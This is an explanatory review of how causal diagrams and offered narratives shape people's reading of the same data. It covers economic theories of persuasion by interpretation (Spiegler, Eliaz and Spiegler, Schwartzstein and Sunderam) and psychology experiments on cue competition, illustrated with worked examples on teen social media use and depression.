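# How People Read the Same Data Through Different Causal Models, and How Offered Interpretations Steer Their Choices

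## Causal models, wrong models and what framing means here

A causal model is an account of which things affect which. People who accept the same data can still disagree about what to do if they hold different causal models. Over the past decade, economists have developed theories of how one person can change another's choice by offering a causal model without any new facts, and experiments now test those theories.

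Heavy social media use among teenagers, for example, is correlated with depression, and a parent has to decide whether to ban social media at home. *Causal Narratives* (Charles and Kendall, 2025) describes two accounts that both fit this correlation but support opposite decisions. In the first, social media use causes depression (ban → use → depression), so the parent should impose a ban because cutting use would reduce depression. In the second, depression causes teenagers to use social media more (ban → use ← depression). A ban would then cut use without reducing depression, so the parent has no reason to impose one.

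Researchers have not settled which account is closer to the truth. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* reports that the direction of the relationship remains unclear, partly because most earlier studies measured each teenager only once. *A mixed-methods study of depressive-symptom severity among Thai university students* adds that loneliness or poor sleep may raise both social media use and depression. Following the same people over time helps somewhat. In a cohort of 2,350 London pupils, *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* reports that those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at age 11–12 had 1.47 times the odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13–15, compared with those who spent half an hour or less. The later symptoms cannot have caused the use at 11–12, but loneliness that began before then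 could have caused both.

### Three structures and the correlations they imply

The data-generating process is the true mechanism that produced the observations. A subjective causal model is a person's account of that mechanism, right or wrong. The arrows above form causal diagrams, or directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. A diagram doesn't specify how strong each effect is. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) treats a diagram as a blueprint for simulating data. The simulation first draws a value for every variable that has no causes in the diagram, then follows the arrows and draws a value for each effect, given its causes.

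Three variables joined by two arrows can form a chain, a common cause or a collider. In each of them the middle variable is correlated with both outer ones. The structures differ in how the outer variables relate to each other, a pattern that Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, state formally:

| Structure | Example | Are the outer variables correlated? | Are they correlated once the middle variable is fixed? |
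|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | ban → use → depression | Yes | No |
| Common cause | use ← loneliness → depression | Yes | No |
| Collider | ban → use ← depression | No | Yes |

(Each "yes" has rare exceptions, when the strengths of the effects happen to cancel exactly.)

In the chain (first row), a ban can affect depression only by changing social media use, so among teenagers who use social media equally, those with a ban are no less depressed than those without. In the common-cause model (second row), loneliness is the only reason use and depression are correlated, so the correlation disappears among equally lonely teenagers.

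Fixing the middle variable in a collider creates a correlation between otherwise unrelated causes. Ambuehl and Thysen explain this with the equation K = I + J. If I and J are the numbers on two dice and K is their total, then over all throws, the number on one die doesn't help predict the other. But among throws that total seven, a 2 on one die must go with a 5 on the other, and a 6 with a 1. Once K is fixed, a larger I means a smaller J. Neither die affects the other, and the correlation comes entirely from looking only at throws with the same total. In Pearl's version, two coins are tossed and we learn only that at least one landed tails. If the first coin is heads, the second must be tails, but if the first is tails, the second could be either.

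The same thing happens with bans. Take an invented population of 400 teenagers in which depression drives use, and half the families impose a ban without regard to the child's mood:

| | Depressed, heavy use | Depressed, light use | Not depressed, heavy use | Not depressed, light use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban (200) | 40 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Ban (200) | 20 | 30 | 15 | 135 |

The ban does nothing for depression, since 50 of the 200 teenagers in each row are depressed. The chain still seems very natural to someone who looks only at two other facts: heavy use is much rarer under a ban, and heavy users are depressed much more often than light users (44% against 15%). Among heavy users alone, the ban even looks harmful, because 57% of those with a ban are depressed, compared with 40% of those without. A teenager who keeps up heavy use despite a ban probably has a strong reason for it, and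 in this population the reason is often depression.

"Collider" names a position in a diagram. In ban → use ← depression, the third variable, use, is the collider, but the "collider interpretation" in the experiments puts the outcome in that position (action → outcome ← third variable). Charles and Kendall illustrate it with a gun rights activist who argues that citizens should arm themselves because criminals have guns (arm citizens → public safety ← criminals). *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) uses older names, "lever" for the chain and "threat" for this kind of collider. An interpretation, or narrative, here means a causal or statistical account of known data that someone else offers and that adds no new observations.

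### Wrong models and fit

A model's fit, or likelihood, is the probability it assigns to the observed data. A model is misspecified if no parameter values make it match the data-generating process. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, define this in terms of the set of probability distributions a person considers, one for each value of the parameters. The model is correctly specified if the set contains the true distribution and misspecified otherwise.

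Their example is a coin that lands heads half the time, watched by someone who considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible chances of heads. None of these is right, so the model is misspecified. After enough flips, this person will still be almost certain that the chance is 0.6, because 0.6 fits best. A run of 100 flips with 50 heads is about 800 times as probable under 0.6 as under 0.3, the next best. In general, belief concentrates on the parameter value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the model. If the person considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally far from 0.5, belief never settles and keeps swinging between near-certainty in one and in the other.

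So more data won't necessarily correct a wrong model. This result assumes that the person never suspects that every possibility under consideration is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo think this assumption is natural for a bias that people don't notice in themselves, but less so for people who know that their models are approximations. Much of the experimental work bears on how readily real people discard a model that conflicts with the data.

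In a causal diagram, the parameters are the strengths of the arrows. The chain is misspecified for the invented population above because no set of strengths would make use correlate with both the ban and depression while leaving depression equally common with and without a ban. But this definition misses some wrong causal models. If someone records only use and depression, then use → depression and depression → use can each reproduce the data perfectly, so neither is misspecified in Esponda and Pouzo's sense, even though at least one is wrong about what a ban would do.

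### When data can settle a disagreement

How far data can settle a disagreement about causes depends on which variables people have recorded, how many observations they have, and which diagrams they are comparing.

Whether an interpretation can be refuted depends partly on which data people have. A parent who has seen the whole table for the 400 teenagers, and knows that it reflects stable frequencies, has no good reason to believe the chain. The chain implies that depression should be rarer under a ban, and it isn't. It also implies that the ban should make no difference to depression rates among heavy users, but the two rates are 57% and 40%. Without the information about bans, the parent would see only the correlation between use and depression, which fits both interpretations.

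Sometimes there are too few data to tell which model is right. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor who is considering backing an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. Suppose that the true chance of success, θ, is the same for every startup, and that the investor considered every value of θ equally likely before seeing the record. The fit of the true model is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all values of θ, which is 1/60, or 1.7%. The entrepreneur proposes that the chance of success changed after the second failure to a new value, unrelated to the earlier one. The fit of this model is the average of (1 − θ)² multiplied by the average of θ³, or 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is 8.3%. The wrong model fits five times as well, and it raises the predicted chance of success for the next startup from 57%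 to 80%.

A factor of five is fairly weak evidence. An investor who initially saw a 50% chance of a change after the second startup should now put it at 83%, while one who initially saw a 5% chance should put it at about 21%. Both are using the evidence correctly. A longer record does not necessarily protect the investor, since, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out, it gives the entrepreneur more opportunities to say that this time is different.

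Sometimes the models are observationally equivalent, meaning that no amount of passive observation can tell them apart. In *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (1990), Verma and Pearl proved a simple test for this. Two diagrams are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "uncoupled head-to-head" nodes, which are variables with arrows coming in from two others that aren't linked to each other. The chain use → loneliness → depression and the common cause use ← loneliness → depression pass the test, because both link loneliness to the other two variables and neither has arrows that meet. A ban should help if time online makes teenagers lonely and loneliness makes them depressed, but not if loneliness leads them both to go online and to become depressed. A survey that measured only these three things couldn't show which model is right, even if it covered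 a million teenagers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) shows that a collider can be identified from its pattern of correlations. If the outer variables are uncorrelated overall but correlated once the middle one is fixed, the collider is the only one of these diagrams that explains the pattern without coincidence. This assumes that no unrecorded variable is at work, because several other structures could produce the same pattern if there were hidden common causes. Charles and Kendall tell their subjects that no hidden variables exist, but real parents cannot assume this.

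Equivalent models can also lead to opposite choices when all three variables are linked. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) has a table of 850 patients who received one of two treatments, A or B. Overall, 56% of those on A and 54% of those on B had the good outcome. But when the patients are divided by a third variable, B is ahead in both groups, by 50% to 25% in one and by 90% to 80% in the other, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Pearl shows that the right choice depends on what the third variable is. If it is the patients' sex, which may influence both who gets which treatment and who recovers, the treatments should be compared within groups. Weighting the groups by their size then gives 64% for B and 44% for A. If it is blood pressure after treatment, through which the treatment has part of its effect, the overall figures are the right ones and A is slightly better.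 The two causal diagrams can generate exactly the same tables, so choosing between them requires information that the table doesn't contain.

Outside knowledge can come from timing, as in the London cohort, or from an intervention, which sets a variable's value in a way that overrides its usual causes. If families tossed a coin to decide whether to impose a ban, comparing those with and without bans would show whether bans reduce depression.

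When two people disagree, an observer cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether either is making a demonstrable error. If the data refute one interpretation, anyone with the same data can show that acting on it is an error. If the data are scarce or the models are equivalent, one of the two people may well be wrong, but nobody can tell which from the data they share, and calling either of them irrational would need further argument.

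### Framing by interpretation

Psychologists usually use "framing" differently, to mean describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In the standard example, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and a programme that saves 200 of them sounds better than one under which 400 die, although the two programmes are the same. Anyone who accepts one description has to accept the other. The two accounts of social media, however, are rival claims about the world and cannot both be the whole truth. It can therefore be sensible to change one's mind on hearing a causal interpretation, but not on hearing "400 die" instead of "200 saved".

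Interpretation also differs from the persuasion that economists have traditionally studied. In the traditional account, as Barron and Fries describe it, people respond to a claim only if they believe that the speaker knows facts they lack. For example, an estate agent might persuade a buyer by revealing that a school is about to open nearby. The agent might instead say, in an example from Schwartzstein and Sunderam, that house prices in the area are high because of the schools. The buyer may already know about both the prices and the schools, in which case the agent adds only the claim that one causes the other.

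That "because" can still teach the buyer something if it is true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of an interpretation on the listener's welfare into two components in their *Online Appendix*. The "information component" is what the listener would gain by replacing their initial model with the true one. The "framing component" is the further gain or loss from holding the persuader's model instead of the true one. Neither component involves new data. A parent who had never considered that depression might drive social media use could learn a good deal just from hearing the idea.

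## How theory says a wrong model turns accurate data into a choice

A theory of how interpretations change choices has to explain what people believe once they have adopted a causal model, and which model they adopt when offered several. Most economists who study causal interpretations give the same answer to the first question, but they have proposed contradictory rules for the second.

### From a diagram to a belief

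The shared answer comes from *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014; final version 2016). Spiegler assumes that people read frequencies off the data correctly and then combine them according to their causal diagram.

For an action a, a third variable z and an outcome y, the rules of probability guarantee that p(a, z, y) = p(a) × p(z | a) × p(y | a, z). The factorization formula also has one term per variable, but it conditions each variable only on its direct causes in the diagram. If the diagram leaves out a real dependence, so does the belief. Extra arrows do no harm here, since they only keep more of the data in the calculation.

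The true chance of the outcome after each action, and the chance that each interpretation implies, are as follows (each sum runs over the values of z):

- Truth: p(y | a) = Σ p(y | z, a) p(z | a)
- Chain (a → z → y): p(y | a) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | a)
- Collider (a → y ← z): p(y | a) = Σ p(y | z, a) p(z)

The chain model omits a from the first term, as if the action made no difference to the outcome once z is known. The collider model instead omits a from the second term, as if z were equally common whatever the action.

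The main dataset in Charles and Kendall reduces to four equally likely rows. The paper gives its variables neutral labels, but to illustrate, suppose some people take a supplement, some recover, and a blood marker appears only in those who did both.

| Took the supplement (a) | Has the marker (z) | Recovered (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Half of those who took the supplement recovered, and so did half of those who didn't. The supplement has no effect on recovery, but taking it and recovering both affect the marker (a → z ← y).

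Someone who believes the chain thinks the supplement produces the marker, which produces recovery. Everyone with the marker recovered, compared with one in three of those without it. Half of those who took the supplement have the marker, so their chance of recovery seems to be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Nobody else has the marker, so their chance seems to be 1/3. Every frequency in this calculation is accurate. The mistake is to apply the one-in-three figure to everyone without the marker, when none of the supplement takers among them recovered and half of the others did.

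Someone who believes the collider model treats the marker as a separate condition that a quarter of people have whether or not they take the supplement. Supplement takers recovered if they had the marker and not otherwise, so their chance of recovery seems to be 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4. Without the supplement, people who lack the marker recover half the time. Nobody in the table has the marker without having taken the supplement, so the believer has to guess that group's chance of recovery, γ. The overall chance without the supplement is then 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × γ = 3/8 + γ/4, which is between 3/8 and 5/8, so the supplement looks harmful whatever the guess.

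To see what these beliefs do to a choice, suppose that the decision-maker picks d, the frequency with which a = 1. A good outcome is worth 1, and moving d away from one half costs c(d − 1/2)². If p₁ and p₀ are the believed chances of a good outcome with a = 1 and a = 0, the expected payoff is

d p₁ + (1 − d) p₀ − c(d − 1/2)².

This is highest where the gain from a small increase in d equals its cost, which means p₁ − p₀ = 2c(d − 1/2). Charles and Kendall set c = 2/3, which gives d = 1/2 + 3/4 × (p₁ − p₀).

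| Model | p₁ | p₀ | Best d | Payoff the model promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chain | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Collider, γ = 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Collider, γ = 1 | 1/4 | 5/8 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

So the same four rows can support giving the supplement either more or less than half the time. Someone who acts on the chain expects an average of 0.54 but will get 0.46, because the extra doses cost something but bring no benefit.

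Counting recoveries with and without the supplement gives the right answer directly, but Spiegler argues that people may reason through the chain because they often have only parts of the table. They may know from one source how the supplement relates to the marker and from another how the marker relates to recovery. The chain is a natural way to join the two, and Spiegler shows that a simple procedure for filling in missing data can lead to the same beliefs as the factorization formula. This argument is weaker when people have the full table, as they do in some of the experiments.

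Some wrong diagrams are easier to catch than others. The central result of *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (Spiegler, 2016) is that a person's forecasts are never biased on average if and only if the diagram is "perfect", meaning that whenever two variables both cause a third, an arrow also links those two. Chains are perfect. In the supplement table, half the people took the supplement, so the chain implies the correct overall recovery rate of (2/3 + 1/3)/2 = 1/2. The collider, which isn't perfect, implies a rate between 31% and 44%, depending on γ. Someone who believed the collider and compared that rate with the actual 50% would notice that something was wrong.

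Someone using a perfect diagram can still badly mispredict what an action would do. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, describe a result by Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss about medical studies that use a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Suppose all variables are normally distributed, and salt intake is uncorrelated with longevity but both correlate with blood pressure. A researcher who assumes salt → blood pressure → longevity will multiply the two correlations with blood pressure to infer the correlation between salt and longevity. Because salt and longevity are actually uncorrelated, the squares of those two correlations can add up to at most 1, so the inferred correlation can be as high as 0.5, when each is about 0.71. With a longer chain of well-chosen intermediate variables, the inferred correlation can come arbitrarily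 close to 1.

Wrong beliefs can also change the data that support them. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with Spiegler's "Dieter's Dilemma", in which someone mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause and can take a supplement that hides the symptom. While they don't take it, the symptom and the disease occur together, so the supplement looks worthwhile. If they always take it, the symptom disappears and no longer correlates with the disease, so the supplement looks useless. They end up taking it some of the time. Spiegler calls this a personal equilibrium, in which the person's choices are best given their beliefs, and those beliefs come from fitting their causal diagram to data that the choices helped produce.

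### Adopting the most hopeful model

The best-case rule comes from Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*. They assume that the public adopts whichever pair of interpretation and policy would give the highest payoff if the interpretation were true. They argue that hopeful beliefs are pleasant and that, in politics, a false one does a voter almost no harm, because one voter has very little influence over policy. The argument is much weaker for a patient choosing a treatment, who bears the full consequences of a mistake.

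A 2018 draft of the article gives an example from foreign policy. A country chooses between a hawkish and a dovish policy towards a hostile regime, which falls half the time under either policy. Nationalism in the regime's country is strong only when the policy is hawkish and the regime survives. In the chain (policy → nationalism → regime), a hawkish policy stirs up nationalism, and the regime never falls when nationalism is strong, so a dovish policy looks better. In the collider (policy → regime ← nationalism), nationalism affects the regime but doesn't depend on policy. The regime has always fallen when a hawkish policy coincided with weak nationalism, so a hawkish policy looks better.

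How much each interpretation promises depends on how often the country has been hawkish in the past:

| Past frequency of hawkish policy | Chain: believed chance that the regime falls | Collider: believed chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 25% if hawkish, 50% if dovish | 100% if hawkish, 50% if dovish |
| 59% | 35% if hawkish, 71% if dovish | 71% if hawkish, 35% if dovish |
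| Almost always | 50% if hawkish, 100% if dovish | 50% if hawkish, 25% if dovish |

(The collider figures assume that the regime would survive if nationalism were strong under a dovish policy, a combination that practically never occurs in the data.)

After a long dovish period, the collider is the more hopeful interpretation because it implies that a hawkish turn would almost certainly bring the regime down, so the public turns hawkish. Strong nationalism then becomes more common, which makes the opportunity look rarer and a dovish policy look more promising under the chain. The two interpretations are equally attractive when policy has been hawkish about 59% of the time. Eliaz and Spiegler read this equilibrium as either a public split between two camps or a public that swings between interpretations.

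They also prove a more general result for cases in which the action really has no effect. If people consider only perfect diagrams, and the available stories can favour either action, then exactly two policies survive, one on each side of the policy that is actually best, so no single interpretation can prevail.

The supplement table shows why. Suppose that everyone adopted the chain and that their choices generated each new table. The frequency of supplement use would settle at about 0.82. Because the chain is perfect, it correctly implies that half of people recover at that frequency. Its predicted payoff is therefore 0.50 minus the cost of so many doses, or 0.43. The true model's predicted payoff is 0.50, so a hopeful public would switch to it. But if everyone believed the true model and chose d = 1/2, the data would return to the original four rows, where the chain's predicted payoff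 is 0.54, so the true model can't prevail alone either.

Eliaz and Spiegler point out a weakness in their own account, which is that the data supporting one interpretation often refute the other. In the foreign-policy example, anyone who accepts the chain's figures on how policy affects nationalism can see that the two are related, but the collider requires them to be independent. In the collider's figures, policy and the regime's fate are related even when nationalism is held fixed, which the chain rules out. Someone who noticed this might distrust both narratives, but Eliaz and Spiegler think it equally natural to conclude that all narratives are wrong and keep the more comforting one. Experiments in which subjects can check the data are needed to find out whether people do notice.

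Later work extends the rule to groups and to the media. *False Narratives and Political Mobilization* (Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler, 2022) models a society of several groups, in which false narratives help hold a coalition together. Ambuehl and colleagues report that such coalitions often do best by crediting the exclusion of some other group for good outcomes that their own policies produced. In *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2026), media companies keep their audiences engaged by giving them hopeful beliefs. The selection of stories that works best for the companies includes false ones, and it can polarize the audience without conveying any information.

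In *Misspecified Politics and the Recurrence of Populism* (Levy, Razin and Young, 2022), voters never change models, and the models' predictions instead affect turnout. Some voters hold the correct model, in which several policies matter, and others hold a simpler one that omits some of those policies. Turnout depends on how much better voters expect their own side's policy to be.

A simplified version shows how this produces cycles. Suppose two policies each yield one unit of benefit per unit of effort, and the mainstream party always uses them in equal amounts. Voters who ignore the second policy will credit the first with two units. They conclude that the government is doing far too little of it, turn out in large numbers and win. Their party then pursues only the first policy, the data show that it yields one unit, and their enthusiasm fades. The mainstream party returns to power, and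 its mix of policies produces the misleading data again. Ambuehl and colleagues call the source of the error omitted-variable bias. Feedback corrects the mistaken estimate, but voters keep the simple model because nobody questions which policies it leaves out.

### Adopting the model that fits best

Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people judge interpretations by how well they explain what happened. A listener compares the available models and adopts the one with the highest fit. If h is the record, ω is whatever the listener is uncertain about (such as an entrepreneur's chance of success) and μ₀ is the listener's initial belief about ω, the fit of model m is

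Pr(h | m, μ₀) = ∫ π_m(h | ω) dμ₀(ω),

where π_m(h | ω) is the probability of the record under the model for a given ω. The persuader sees the record first and then proposes whichever well-fitting model leads to the choice the persuader wants.

This rule leaves out several things that a careful listener would consider. Listeners don't judge how plausible a model was before they saw its fit, don't invent models of their own beyond a default, and don't allow for the persuader having designed the model after seeing the record. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend this last assumption by noting that even social scientists find it hard to correct for such flexibility. They report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders or when they average over models.

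The main constraint on persuaders is a trade-off between fit and the movement of beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new belief in any particular ω as

new belief = initial belief × π_m(h | ω) / fit.

Since π_m(h | ω) can't exceed 1, a model can multiply the belief in any possibility by at most 1/fit. If the record was nearly certain under the model, fit is close to 1, so beliefs can hardly change.

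In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, a basketball player makes one free throw, and nobody could use it to convince us that the player is the next LeBron James. If one player in a million is that good and the listener's default model gives a 75% chance of making the shot, the listener will adopt a rival model only if its fit is at least 75%. The rival model can therefore raise the probability of a new LeBron James from one in a million to at most one in 750,000. In the startup example, by contrast, a persuader only has to match the true model's fit of 1/60, so the probability of a belief can increase up to sixtyfold. Very random records leave the most room for persuasion, because even the true model fits them poorly.

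Under the fit rule, competition between persuaders tends to favour explanations that fit the data too well, rather than true ones. A rival to the entrepreneur could claim that outside circumstances made all five results inevitable, whatever the entrepreneur's ability. If the investor is willing to consider this model, its fit is 1, and it leaves the investor's belief about the entrepreneur where it was before the first startup. Competition can therefore cancel out the data. Even an adviser who wants the investor to hold the correct belief may do better with a false model that fits closely and leads to that belief than with the true model, which a competitor could beat.

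Persuaders have even more power if they can speak to people privately. Listeners with different initial beliefs or default models will accept different stories, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam give cases in which a persuader can convince two people separately but not with any message they both hear.

All this assumes that the persuader knows the data before speaking. Chiara Aina's *Tailored Stories* (2025) studies persuaders who must commit to their interpretations before the data arrive. They can still fit the story to the facts by offering several stories in advance, so that the data determine which one the audience adopts.

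Suppose a client thinks there is a 50% chance that a fund manager is skilled. Before the annual results, the fund's salesperson offers two accounts. In one, skilled managers always beat the market and unskilled ones do so a quarter of the time. In the other, skilled managers invest for the long run and always trail the market at first, while unskilled ones trail it a quarter of the time. If the fund beats the market, the first account fits better, because that result had a probability of 62.5% under the first account and 37.5% under the second. The client therefore adopts the first account and concludes there is an 80% chance that the manager is skilled. If the fund trails the market, the second account fits better by the same margin, and the client again concludes there is an 80% chance that the manager is skilled.

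A client who kept to one model could never reason this way, because within any single model, if one result raises the probability of skill, the other must lower it. Committing in advance does restrict the salesperson somewhat. Each account must fit its own result at least as well as the other account does, so with two possible results, the two fits add up to at least 1. By the bound above, the salesperson can then at most double the initial probability if it is to end up equally high after either result. A client who began at 10% could reach at most 20%.

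The fit rule is hard to apply to causal diagrams because few people could do the calculations in their heads. In the supplement table, the true diagram fits best, followed by the chain and then the collider. If each diagram is given its best-fitting strengths, 100 observations in the table's proportions are about 480,000 times as probable under the true diagram as under the chain, and about 4,900 times as probable under the chain as under the collider. Ambuehl and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to check whether a correlation that a diagram implies is in the data at all.

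### Weighting several models, or guarding against the worst

Someone who follows the fit rule uses only the model that fits the data best. A Bayesian would instead average the models' predictions, weighting each in proportion to the model's initial plausibility times its fit. In the startup example, an investor who follows the fit rule accepts the entrepreneur's forecast of an 80% chance of success. A Bayesian who initially gave the two models equal weight would predict 76%, and one who initially gave the entrepreneur's model only 5% would predict 62%.

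With a lot of data, though, Bayesian weighting and the fit rule give nearly the same result, because the best-fitting model gets almost all the weight, as in the coin example. After 100 observations of the supplement table, a Bayesian who considered only the chain and the collider, and initially found them equally plausible, would be almost certain of the chain, although both models are wrong. A Bayesian who also considered the true model would reject both. So people who have seen a lot of data and still compromise between two models may be averaging them, but not with the weights Bayes' rule requires. Someone who gave the chain and the collider equal weight would choose a d between 0.48 and 0.58, which is close to the correct 0.50 only because the two models' errors offset each other.

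The last rule comes from research on ambiguity, where people don't know the relevant probabilities. Ambuehl and Thysen treat the choice between two models this way. If all we know is that one of the models may be true, each recommendation has one payoff if its own model is right and another if the rival is. The best-case rule (max-max) compares the recommendations by their highest payoffs, and the worst-case rule (max-min) compares them by their lowest. Experiments on ambiguity have generally found that people are cautious, so Ambuehl and Thysen expect worst-case choices here too.

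For the supplement, with γ set at one half, the payoffs are:

| Recommendation | If the chain is true | If the collider is true | If the supplement has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain's (d = 0.75) | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Collider's (d = 0.31) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Truth's (d = 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Between the chain and the collider, a hopeful person follows the chain, which could yield 0.54. A cautious person follows the collider, because the investment it implies yields at least 0.40 under either model, while the chain's could yield only 0.27. For the linear models in their experiment, Ambuehl and Thysen prove that this cautious, worst-case rule always selects the model with the lower predicted payoff. They also consider people who worry that neither model is right and that their investment may achieve nothing. Those people should pick whichever model implies the smallest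 investment.

A false model that predicts bad enough outcomes can change a cautious person's choice, even when the data count heavily against it. Between the true model and the collider model, someone following the worst-case rule chooses the collider, because if the collider were right, the true model's recommendation would do slightly worse than the collider's (0.38 against 0.40). The rule ignores how badly the collider fits the data.

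The table below gives the predicted d for each rule when the supplement data are plentiful and the decision-maker considers only the two interpretations named. "Truth" is the interpretation in which the supplement has no effect on recovery. The collider's d is a range because γ is unknown, but the value of γ doesn't change the model each rule selects. The best-case rule gives a different d from the fit and worst-case rules when the chain is paired with the truth, and the worst-case rule gives a different d from the other two when the chain is paired with the collider.

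| Adoption rule | Chain against collider | Chain against truth | Collider against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-case rule | Chain: 0.75 | Chain: 0.75 | Truth: 0.50 |
| Best fit | Chain: 0.75 | Truth: 0.50 | Truth: 0.50 |
| Bayesian weighting | Almost entirely chain: 0.75 | Almost entirely truth: 0.50 | Almost entirely truth: 0.50 |
| Equal weights, whatever the fit | 0.48 to 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.45 |
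| Worst-case rule | Collider: 0.22 to 0.41 | Truth: 0.50 | Collider: 0.22 to 0.41 |

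## Earlier psychology experiments: the same evidence under two causal stories

All these rules assume that a person's causal model affects what they conclude from data. Psychologists tested that assumption well before economists studied the subject. They showed people identical evidence and varied only what they believed about its causes, or how easily they could fit it into a causal story.

### Do causes compete when effects don't?

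Waldmann and Holyoak (1992), in *Predictive and Diagnostic Learning Within Causal Models*, showed descriptions of fictitious people to 24 students in Frankfurt. They told half the students that a virus was changing people's appearance, and asked them who had the disease. They told the other half that some people's appearance provoked a new emotional response in observers, and asked them who would provoke it. The features in the descriptions were therefore effects of the disease for the first group and causes of the emotional response for the second.

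In the first 48 descriptions, everyone with pale skin had the disease (or provoked the response) and nobody else did. In the next 96, the pale people were also underweight, while everyone else had normal weight. The students then rated whether each feature was an effect of the disease (or a cause of the response), from −10 (definitely not) to +10 (definitely).

Students who saw the features as causes rated being underweight far below being pale. Among those who saw them as effects, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Both judgments are sensible. For the first group, paleness already explained the emotional response, and since no underweight person had normal skin, the students couldn't tell whether weight mattered. Most of them said so without being asked. But a disease can easily cause both paleness and weight loss, so the second group had no reason to doubt one effect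 after finding the other.

This result challenged theories in which people learn links between cues and outcomes without representing which causes which. The best known of these is Rescorla and Wagner's, which they developed to explain findings from animal experiments. Rats that have learned to expect a shock after a tone learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone, an effect called blocking. In the theory, the strength V of each cue that is present changes on every trial by

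ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV),

where λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and α and β are learning rates. Once the tone predicts the shock perfectly, ΣV equals λ, so the light gains nothing. Nothing in the equation depends on whether a cue is a cause or an effect, so the theory implies the same blocking under both of the stories that the students heard.

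The results of Waldmann and Holyoak's second experiment seemed to fit the associative theory better. They asked 20 students to rate how well each feature predicted the disease or the response, and the students now gave being underweight lower ratings under both stories. Waldmann and Holyoak argued that many things besides a virus can make someone underweight, so low weight is a poor sign of this disease even if the disease always causes it. They tested this in a third experiment, where another 24 students learned about buttons connected to a bank's alarm, a setting in which they had no such background knowledge. The buttons either switched the alarm on or lit up when it was on. Students rated the redundant button significantly lower only when the buttons were causes.

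Shanks and Lopez (1996), in *Causal order does not affect cue selection in human associative learning*, raised several objections. Students in the first experiment saw paleness go with the disease 72 times but low weight only 48 times, so a difference in ratings might simply reflect more practice. The most important finding in the alarm experiment was that a group of only 12 people showed no significant difference. They might also have assumed that the second light had been on all along without their being told.

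Shanks and Lopez therefore compared cues that students had seen equally often. In one version of their first experiment, with 64 students, the task was to diagnose diseases from symptoms. Symptom A always appeared with symptom B, and B on its own also meant disease 1. Symptom C always appeared with symptom D, but D on its own meant no disease. If cues compete, A should seem less important than C, because B already accounts for disease 1. In another version, the cues were foods and the outcomes were the allergic reactions they caused. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated cues like A 50 on average and cues like C 75. The gap did not differ significantly between the two versions.

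But this gap doesn't rule out causal reasoning. Disease 1 produced symptom A in only half of its cases, while disease 2 always produced symptom C, so a student estimating how strongly each disease causes its symptom should also rate C higher. Shanks and Lopez removed this difference in a later experiment with 52 students. Each disease produced its target symptom half the time, and every patient with either symptom had the corresponding disease, so the two symptoms were also equally reliable as diagnostic signs. The gap shrank but persisted, at 58 against 67, which is the hardest of their results for the causal account to explain.

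Waldmann and Holyoak (1997), in *Determining whether causal order affects cue selection in human contingency learning*, replied that the students may never have formed the intended causal model. A "disease" can be just a name for a set of symptoms, and the instructions didn't say that the disease caused the symptoms. Waldmann and Holyoak also reanalysed the versions that used the names of real foods and symptoms, and found that the two kinds of cue differed by 41 points when the cues were causes but only 14 when they were effects. This is weak evidence, because they picked out one comparison after seeing the results, and the versions that labelled the cues with letters showed no such pattern.

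*Competition Among Causes But Not Effects in Predictive and Diagnostic Learning* (Waldmann, 2000) answered the objection about practice more directly with a new experiment. Twenty-four students in Munich imagined a box with four lamps on the front and a fifth, which they couldn't see, on the back. Half of them learned that switching on a front lamp might turn on the back lamp, and the other half that the back lamp might turn on the front ones. At first they saw the state of only one front lamp, say the red one, which always matched the back lamp. Later they sometimes saw the red and white lamps and sometimes the green and blue ones. The two lamps in each pair were on or off together, and they always matched the back lamp.

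Students saw the redundant white lamp as often as the green and blue lamps. When the front lamps were causes, nine of the 12 students rated white below green and blue. When the front lamps were effects, all 12 gave all four lamps the same rating. Another experiment showed that a symptom is a weaker sign of one disease when a second disease also produces it. This supported the earlier explanation of why low weight had received poor ratings.

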